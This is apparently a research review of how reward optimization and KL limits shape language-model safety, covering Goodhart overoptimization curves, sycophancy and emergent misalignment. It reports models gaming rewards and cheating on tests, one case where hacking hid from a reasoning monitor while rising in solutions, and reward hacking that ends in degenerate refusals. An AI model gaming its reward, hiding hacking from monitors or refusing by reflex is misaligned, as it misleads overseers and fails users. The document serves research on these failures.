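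The shape of a reward can affect the direction of optimization when developers combine several goals. Suppose one response would beat the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another would beat it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training does not favour the balanced response. With transformed scores, the probability of the balanced response relative to the other rises by a factor of 1.8 at λ = 1. The transformed sum also did better than the raw sum with best-of-n for n up to 191, or about 4.3 nats, where the policy is still too close to its base for much reward hacking. With a single reward, the transformation would make no difference to best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses.

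*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to rewards without errors. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base policy and any biases it has, so the user's true preferences may not be the best reward to train on. In the earlier refuse-or-comply example, λ = 2.2 raises a refusal rate of 50% to 90%, but would raise one of 1% to only about 8%. A shaped reward could give refusals more weight on prompts where the base policy rarely refuses.

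### What a matched-KL test must hold fixed

Apart from the reward-shape study, none of these experiments compares rewards at a known K.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Other differences | How the team chose checkpoints | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Starting model, prompts, GRPO | None intended | After 30 steps | Penalty only |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, advice and code | Starting model, prompts, algorithm | Probably distance moved | Reward plateau or coherence limit | Not reported |
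| Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, cheating on tests | Starting model, tasks, algorithm | None intended | At the same step | Not reported |
| OLMo 3 audit | Base model | Training data | Released models | Not reported |
| Cho and colleagues | Starting model within each pair | Data, sometimes algorithm | Released models and early stopping | Penalty only |
| Wang and colleagues, Google, reward shapes | Starting model, prompts, PPO, reward model | Strength of KL penalty | Approximately equal K | Matched |

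In a better test, researchers would train copies of one model on the same prompts, in the same proportions and with the same algorithm, and change only the reward. They would measure K over whole responses to harmful prompts, in the format the safety test uses. An average over all prompts is not enough, because *SAVeR²* found high divergence on safety prompts and very little on general ones in the same model.

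The number of training examples cannot replace K either. *DataShield* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different sets of 1,000 harmless examples, chosen for a high or low risk of weakening safety. Models trained on low-risk examples responded to harmful prompts much as the original model did, while those trained on high-risk examples gave harmful answers in several categories.

Even on harmful prompts, the total divergence does not show where in the response a model has changed. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies its KL penalty only to safety-related tokens, leaving a model freer to change the rest of its answer during fine-tuning. Two policies could have equal K on the same prompts even if one changed its decision to refuse and the other changed only its wording. Researchers should therefore report divergence by position in the response as well as in total.

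Matching K is also difficult because different rewards affect different prompts. A reward for refusing dangerous requests will quickly change behaviour on harmful prompts, whereas a reward for correct algebra may hardly affect it. To reach the same K on those prompts, the algebra run might have to continue until the model produced nonsense. If researchers matched K on the training prompts instead, the two models could differ greatly on the harmful ones. Adjusting the penalty or the number of steps will not generally equalize K on both sets of prompts.

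It is probably best to save checkpoints throughout each run and plot safety against √K on harmful prompts. If the amount of optimization determines safety, the curves for different rewards should coincide. If direction matters as the tilted-policy formula predicts, the curves should separate from the start, with initial slopes proportional to ρ. The comparison should include a reversed reward and a random one, and researchers should choose the checkpoints without looking at safety or coherence.

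Such a test also needs about 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe rates of 35% and 39% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce that number, but several training seeds are still necessary to show that the result comes from the reward rather than from chance variation between training runs.

The safety score should come from a judge that played no part in training, and the test should include harmless requests. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen models for safety against a learned reward and found that GRPO did poorly, which the paper attributes to reward hacking that ends in degenerate refusals. Such a model could score well if the test only counted refusals. Matching the average reward is also not enough, because models with similar averages can differ in safety. *Reducing the Probability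 of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares training methods that earn similar average returns but differ in how often the trained models produce bad outputs.

Few studies combine these features. A 2026 experiment by Monteiro Paes and colleagues comes close. Using BeaverTails prompts, they plotted reward against K for three optimization methods starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. However, they varied the method and kept the reward, and they measured success by the safety reward itself. Repeating the experiment with one method, a second reward for helpfulness alone, and an independent judge would test the two views much more directly.

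## Why optimizing an imperfect reward first helps and then harms

The best evidence for tracking the amount of optimization comes from experiments that optimize a policy further and further against a fixed proxy reward. While the proxy reward keeps rising, the gold reward, which represents true quality, often rises, peaks and then falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The pattern supports the strong reading of the scalar view's third premise, that true quality eventually falls. But the peak comes later when the proxy reward is more accurate, and there is no peak when it is exact, so the amount of optimization that does harm depends on the reward.

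### The overoptimization curves

Because K compares methods poorly, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each one. With d = √K, the average gain in gold reward was

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold reward and is zero at the base policy. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the results for each proxy. Roughly, α describes the benefit of moving towards the proxy, and β describes how fast that benefit shrinks.

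The slope of the curve is zero at its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is where ln d = α/β − 1.

| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d where the gain is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β × exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

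The decline after the peak is gradual. The policy loses all its gains only when K reaches four times its peak value with best-of-n, or about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. If the best n were 100, the peak would be at 3.6 nats, and the gold reward would return to its starting value at about 14.5 nats, or an n of roughly 5 million. The peaks are also broad. A policy with 50% more K than the best one keeps 95% of the maximum gain under the best-of-n formula and 98% under the reinforcement-learning formula. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses little average quality, at least where the formulas hold. The formulas can't hold everywhere, since the reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0 and both curves fall without limit at large d.

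The curves are averages over many prompts, and on a single prompt the gold score can fall and then recover as selection increases. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the winning answer described a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55.

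The gold standard here measures general quality, not safety, and the two can diverge, as they did in Anthropic's evasive models. The setup also leaves out errors in the human labels themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that these labels can differ from what people actually want, for instance when a response only appears to meet the labeller's intent. A real reward model inherits those errors too, so its peak may come earlier.

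### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single value of α fitted every size of proxy, so the position of the peak depended only on β. Small changes in β move the peak a long way. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.40 for β, the best K is about 20 nats. If β falls to 0.35, the best K doubles to about 41 nats, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations. A KL limit that suits one reward model could therefore be far too strict or too loose for another, even with the same policy, prompts and algorithm.

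More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons did much better. The team also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

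Developers can also replace the reward model during training. They collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula predicts if k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d:

gain = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The improvement over a single reward model is βd ln k. Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak at d = k × exp(α/β − 1), which is k times the single-model value of d and k² times the single-model value of K. With four reward models, the peak would come at 16 times as much K, and the gain there would be four times as large.

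That is surely too optimistic. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances in d add up, and the team did not test it. Because the slope is infinite at d = 0, it also predicts that gains grow without limit as the reward model is replaced more often. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since each new reward model is trained on the kinds of response that the last one scored too highly. If so, much more optimization does no harm because the reward changes along the way.

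### Similar curves without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the tilted-policy formula in reverse. If a policy is the tilted policy for some reward, then the difference in that reward between two responses is

r(A) − r(B) = [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))] / λ

DPO puts this difference into the preference-model formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the human choices. The policy therefore contains an implied reward, which can be wrong in the same ways as an ordinary one.

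*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven KL penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared each model summary with the one in the dataset, and the share of comparisons the model won served as the gold reward.

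With all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as K grew. Under weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Penalizing long answers changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for length.

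Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than its exact formula.

These results extend the evidence for the scalar view to another family of methods, but they don't isolate the effect of the amount of optimization as well as the earlier experiment did. In DPO the implied reward changes with every update, so a later checkpoint has both moved further from the starting model and learned a different reward. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relation, within each model size, between how well the implied reward predicted human choices and how good the summaries were.

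### How preference data limits the useful amount

Aouad and colleagues try to say how much optimization a given reward can support. In their idealized model, every possible response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant, and developers learn about the rewards only through M comparisons. The expected gain from any policy is then at most

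σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The two terms in the minimum are separate limits on the gain. A policy that moves by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), as in the earlier formula for normally distributed rewards. The M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no basis for choosing among the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean when N is large, so the comparisons limit the gain to about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), however far the policy moves. Gains therefore scale as √min(log M, K).

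If p is 0.01, the two limits meet at 4.1 nats with 3,000 comparisons, and the maximum gain there is 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons, they meet at 8.7 nats, and the maximum gain is 4.2σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 45%, but it more than doubles the useful K. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the formula can show how the budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be.

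To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the square root. They also measured the height of the peak, but the proposed budget depends on how much optimization it takes to reach it. The researchers checked the results by reweighting sampled responses to approximate the tilted policy, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

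The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward should fall. The proxy in its lower bound scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, average proxy reward equals average gold reward for every policy that uses only the comparisons, so a larger K can never make the best policy worse. Too little data then makes gold reward plateau. Gold reward declines only if the proxy systematically overrates some responses and the policy produces them.

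### An example with one exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a bad one, a good one, and one that exploits an error in the reward. The base policy produces them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, although the exploiting response is no better than the bad one. At λ = 2, multiplying each probability by exp(λ × reward) gives 0.50, 3.62 and 0.55. Dividing by their sum, 4.67, gives the good response a probability of 0.78 under the tilted policy.

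| λ | K (nats) | Bad | Good | Exploiting | Good, after correcting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The good share rises from 0.49 to 0.78 at λ = 2, then falls to 0.47 at λ = 4, slightly below its starting value. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.51 to 1.51. In the last column, where the exploiting response has a reward of 0, the good share reaches 0.98 at λ = 4.

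The covariance formula from the section on direction explains why optimization first helps and then harms. A response gains probability as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. The good response has a reward of 1 and the average starts at 0.51, so the good response gains probability at first. Once the average passes 1, at λ = 1.96, the good response loses probability to the exploit. The reward looked excellent before training because its correlation with quality under the base policy is 0.92.

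The exploit does damage only because it outscores the good response. If its reward were 1, the same as the good response's, the good response would stay 49 times as likely as the exploit, and its share would approach 0.98 as λ grew, without ever falling. Lowering the exploit's reward only to 1.5 also helps. The good response's share then peaks at 0.88, at λ = 3.07. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, better reward models also made the peak higher and later.

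The method of optimization matters too. Under best-of-n, the size of the exploit's score advantage over the good response doesn't matter. Best-of-6 gives a good response 93% of the time, well above the tilted policy's best result. But a larger n makes it more likely that at least one sample is the exploit, and by n = 71 the share of good responses is back to 49%.

### Errors that slow progress and errors that reverse it

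An error that has nothing to do with quality only slows the improvement. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows this by splitting the reward into two parts:

r = w × quality + (1 − w) × s

Here s is a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, and w is the weight on real quality. Optimization multiplies the total probability of responses with quality q by exp(λwq), which increases with quality, and by the average of exp(λ(1 − w)s) among those responses. If s is unrelated to quality, this average is the same for every q and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Quality therefore improves exactly as it would from optimizing a perfect reward with strength λw.

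Some of the KL still goes to increasing the noise instead of quality. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in quality, and a given gain in quality takes twice as much KL as it would with a perfect reward. More optimization widens the gap between proxy and gold reward, but gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result and conclude that such noise alone can't explain the fall in gold reward they observed.

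They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stopped helping. The reward model's error is small for typical responses and large for rare ones, so it begins to matter only when the policy makes the rare ones common.

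The three-response example has this structure. The bad and exploiting responses are equally low in quality and together make up 51% of the base policy. At λ = 2, the tilt multiplies the good response's probability by 7.4 before normalization, and the combined probability of the other two by only 2.1. At λ = 4, the factors are 55 and 59. Nearly all of the 59 comes from the exploiting response, although it has a probability of only 1% under the base policy.

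### Rare but enormous errors

How quickly large errors become rare also affects whether a KL limit protects quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. It proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small K.

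If the reward's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², it exceeds a million once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces such responses once in 10,000 times gains at least about 100 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.0017 nats. If the error instead has a light, exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the same change requires about 100 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy matches the base model in 9,999 of 10,000 responses, so its average quality hardly changes despite the large gain in reward.

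This complicates a purely scalar view, because a small K no longer ensures that a high proxy reward reflects real improvement. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. It also predicts wasted optimization more than harm, since average quality stays close to the base level when quality is light-tailed. The problem cannot occur when the reward has a fixed maximum, such as a pass-or-fail score.

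The paper proves the opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the tilted policy's average quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. This result requires independence, which the paper acknowledges real reward models seem to violate. In the three-response example, the exploit is a bounded error and so has no heavy tail, but strong optimization still reverses the gains because the error occurs only in a low-quality response.

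The paper also examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that would raise the average reward much at low KL divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization seen with ordinary reward models. They may matter more for rewards based on outcomes such as money earned, where extreme values are common.

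### The angle between proxy and true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why optimization first helps and then harms. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each policy is a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction in that space. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards disagree, and it is zero only if they rank all policies in the same order. For a single prompt with equally likely responses, the cosine of the angle is the correlation ρ.

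If the angle is below 90° and the policy starts inside the shape, moving straight towards the proxy at first improves the true reward too. Eventually the policy reaches a side, because no action can have a probability below zero. It then has to slide along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Similarly, in the three-response example, while the bad response is common, the policy can raise its reward by replacing it with either of the others. Once the bad response is nearly gone, the reward can rise much further only if the exploit replaces the good response.

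This account leads to a stopping rule. If a developer believes that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. With θ = 30°, training stops when progress has slowed to half the maximum rate. With θ = 60°, it stops after a slowdown of 13%. The rule therefore allows less optimization when the proxy's direction may be further from that of the true reward.

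Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. Without the rule, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, it did not fall, even though the proxies were imperfect. The rule prevented every drop, but it also reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle. It also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the real angle is larger than that limit, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Nobody has shown that the calculation is practical for a large language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses.

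### When there is a single turning point

A less demanding approach is to score a sample of responses with both the proxy and the gold standard and calculate where the gold reward will peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that if true quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, the average quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. The same is true of the tilted policy as λ grows. A developer who finds a peak therefore knows that no larger n or λ will give a better one.

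For the tilted policy, average true reward peaks where the covariance between true and proxy reward reaches zero. In the three-response example, this happens at λ = ½ ln 50 ≈ 1.96, and the share of good responses returns to its starting value at exactly twice that λ.

The paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, but there can be several turning points if quality rises and falls more than once as the proxy score increases. If the example had a fourth response, an excellent one with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 3, the combined share of the two good responses would climb to 0.78, drop to 0.14 at λ = 6 and recover to 0.94 at λ = 12. A fall in quality therefore doesn't prove that further optimization will do harm. Khalaf and colleagues also describe rewards for which quality falls first and then recovers, and others for which it falls from the start.

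In one experiment, the proxy matched the true reward except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower quality. Ordinary best-of-n began to do worse as n grew. A softer version draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × reward). With the best λ, it achieved about 10% more true reward once n reached about 50. Other experiments used small proxies trained on the preferences of a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which means no optimization.

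### Whether misspecification or amount is to blame

The corrected column in the three-response example might suggest that misspecification, not the amount of optimization, causes degradation. Gans proves more generally that if the reward equals true quality, the tilted policy is at least as good as the base policy at every λ.

But the same flawed reward gives a good share of 0.78 at λ = 2 and 0.47 at λ = 4, so the amount of optimization must be part of the explanation for the fall. With a fixed flawed reward of this kind, degradation requires both the flaw and enough optimization to exploit it, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is the real cause.

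The claim is more useful as advice about what to repair. Limiting λ can never raise the good share above 0.78 under the flawed reward, whereas correcting the exploit's reward allows 0.98. Keeping the KL budget chosen for the flawed reward would lose part of this improvement. At 0.46 nats, where the good share peaks under the flawed reward, the corrected reward gives a good share of 0.93, but at 0.71 nats it can bring the share as close to 1 as the developer likes.

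Developers often can't make that correction because they don't know which responses get too high a reward. Limiting the amount of optimization then protects them against errors they haven't found, and Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty in such cases. The penalty doesn't help if optimizing the reward reduces safety from the start, as apparently happened with Anthropic's helpfulness-only preference model on harmful prompts, because there is no safe early phase in which to stop.

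Training can also improve what developers measure without improving the underlying behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, separate from any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

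Even an accurate reward can become misspecified if developers later change their goals, and heavy optimization makes the policy harder to correct when this happens. Gans considers a reward that combines several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with fixed weights. Strong optimization concentrates the policy on the response that is best under those weights. If the weights then change, a lightly optimized policy still produces other responses to select from, while a heavily optimized one may almost never produce the response that developers now want.

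## Whether direction can be measured before training

Direction is useful for prediction only if a developer can measure it before seeing how the trained model behaves. Otherwise, saying that the reward favoured unsafe responses only redescribes a run that went wrong. Researchers have tried to measure direction from reward-model scores, features inside the network, the first update to the weights and the training examples. Reward-model scores have predicted best so far, but they become unreliable as the policy moves away from the base model.

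### Reward scores on the base policy's responses

One can check the sign of the covariance in the formula by sampling responses from the base policy, scoring them with the reward model, and seeing whether the safe ones score higher. Shapira and colleagues did a version of this test for sycophancy. Their g marks responses that agree with a user's false belief, rather than safe responses, so a positive covariance predicts that optimization will increase sycophancy.

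Their main theorem gives the exact change for the tilted policy at any λ. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, the change in its probability is

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of e^(λr) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. At small λ, it is enough to compare the two average rewards.

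The team tested this simpler comparison on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they told a model to agree with the user in 64 responses and to correct the user in 64 others. They sorted the questions by which set of responses had the higher average reward, then ran best-of-n on a different model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy rose with n on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the rest. The sorting therefore predicted the direction of change without using any of the second model's responses.

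The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A version of the second model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the original, but the team reports only the result for all questions combined, and the reward favoured correction on most of them. The theory still allows an overall rise, because the change on each question depends on the size of the reward gap and on p(1 − p) as well as on the gap's sign. But the combined result doesn't show that the sign predicted how PPO changed the model's answers to individual questions.

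The measured gap may also partly reflect style. The agreeing responses came from a model told to support the user, so they probably sounded warmer, and a reward model that scores warm responses higher would appear to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone.

Even if the two average rewards are measured perfectly, predictions based on them are reliable only near the base policy. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose half of the base policy's responses agree with the user and earn a reward of 1, while the other half correct the user. Of the corrections, 99% earn 0 and 1% are excellent and earn 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.03 for correction, so the small-λ formula predicts a steady rise in agreement.

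| λ | K (nats) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 62% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 99% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.80 | Over 100% | 20% |

Agreement returns to 50% by λ = 2.25, where K is only 1.9 nats, about the same as for best-of-16. At larger λ, the prediction has the wrong sign. If the labels were swapped, a reward that favours correction on average would eventually make the policy sycophantic. The exact formula predicts all of this correctly, but m₀ depends heavily on the rare excellent corrections, and a sample of 64 corrections would contain none of them about 53% of the time.

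A developer might measure direction even earlier, from the human comparisons used to train the reward model. If those comparisons fit the preference-model formula exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A base policy that agrees half the time will then agree 60% of the time at λ = 1, the same rate as the raters, and 88% of the time at λ = 5.

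Counting how often raters prefer agreement can give the wrong sign, though. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, and the tenth wins only once in 10,000 comparisons, agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall but has a lower average reward than the correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses, since they may share the misconception in the prompt. Anthropic collected its 2022 comparisons this way.

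The same measurements could be used to set a penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement. When ln(m₁/m₀)/λ is positive, subtracting it from the reward of every agreeing response keeps agreement at its starting rate. Of all policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tilted policy. Shapira and colleagues prove this but did not train a model with the penalty. In the example above, the penalty at λ = 1 would be about 0.83. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

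### Features inside the model

The tilted-policy formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't account for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. This happened in OpenAI's experiment with bad graders. Predicting emergent misalignment requires a way to tell how training on one kind of prompt will affect the model's responses to others.

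Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each active on only some texts. They found a "toxic persona" feature that is normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers. The increase in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

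The team then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when sampled answers still showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had also scored 0% for misalignment on the general questions.

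A rise at 5% may be a correct warning, because ordinary tests can miss the misbehaviour such mixtures cause. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat. When 20% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to answer as a Python string. Some misalignment appeared under that prompt even with 5% insecure code. It is plausible that the feature detected the same hidden problem in the OpenAI models, but this is untested, and their mixtures combined bad code with good code instead of chat.

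The feature can only be measured after some fine-tuning, so it gives early warning rather than a forecast. A developer could still check it on a short trial run before committing to a long one. Wang and colleagues also had an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked 2.1 million features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three related sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but a person would have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

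One could avoid the trial run by passing the training data through the original model and checking which features it activates. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this would work. The researchers found features in four open models that could cause misalignment when strengthened. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated these features, and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did shift behaviour. The form of the text evidently matters as well as its subject.

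They also found that the features that rose most during misaligned fine-tuning were not the ones with the strongest effect on behaviour. Only about a fifth of their hand-picked candidates caused any misalignment. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, so a developer who monitors features has to test what each one does.

### The first update to the weights

Another possibility is to calculate how the first training step will affect answers to unrelated questions. Let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer to such a question minus that of an aligned answer. If the step changes the weights by a small amount u, M changes by approximately the inner product of u with the gradient of M. A positive value means that the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

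In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated this for the first step of supervised fine-tuning on several datasets, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf compared the datasets by the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code with its connection to the prompts destroyed. A random direction gave 0.0000029, so training on any real text seems to push the model slightly in this direction. A developer who ranked datasets by this score would have rejected the harmless chat before the insecure code.

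The measure did detect a difference when Nadaf compared insecure code written without warning with the same code requested for teaching. The first step on the unrequested code raised M more on 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the rise common to both datasets.

The first step also predicted later changes in M, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 up to step 375. These correlations are across questions within a run, so they show that M changes more easily on some questions than on others. They do not show that the measure can identify a dangerous dataset, and M also rose on average with the teaching data. The free-form answers did not follow the expected order. After training on the unrequested code, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. The test was hard because the dataset expected to be safer was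 not safer in this model.

Internal activity again looks more promising than weights. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical responses as if a reckless or a careful speaker had written them, and recorded how its activity differed. The differences in four unrelated subject areas lay largely along the same few directions. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout later fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while the equivalent change to the gradient had no effect. Removing them from the activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may be part of why misaligned answers fell. The structure needed for emergent misalignment apparently exists before fine-tuning, so in principle a developer could measure it then, but they still wouldn't know which data will activate it.

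### Good examples with bad effects

Checking the training examples is much simpler than any of these measurements, and many developers filter out harmful ones in the hope that the model will stay safe. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex is appropriate, such as in animal breeding, then asked the models about gender equality. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

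Advice to keep or share research data had a similar effect on questions about users' privacy, where the rate rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A third dataset, which described risky acts in contexts where they are normal, such as animals leaping from cliffs, worsened advice to people about physical safety. An AI judge had screened all three datasets for misaligned examples, and the team removed those it flagged, generally less than 1%.

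The results for Llama-3-8B show how specific the damage was:

| Test questions | Before training | After breeding data | After research-data advice | After risky-act descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| General misalignment | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A developer who ran only the general test would have missed the problem in every case. Training on the first two datasets made the model much less safe in one respect, but it also roughly halved misaligned advice on physical safety.

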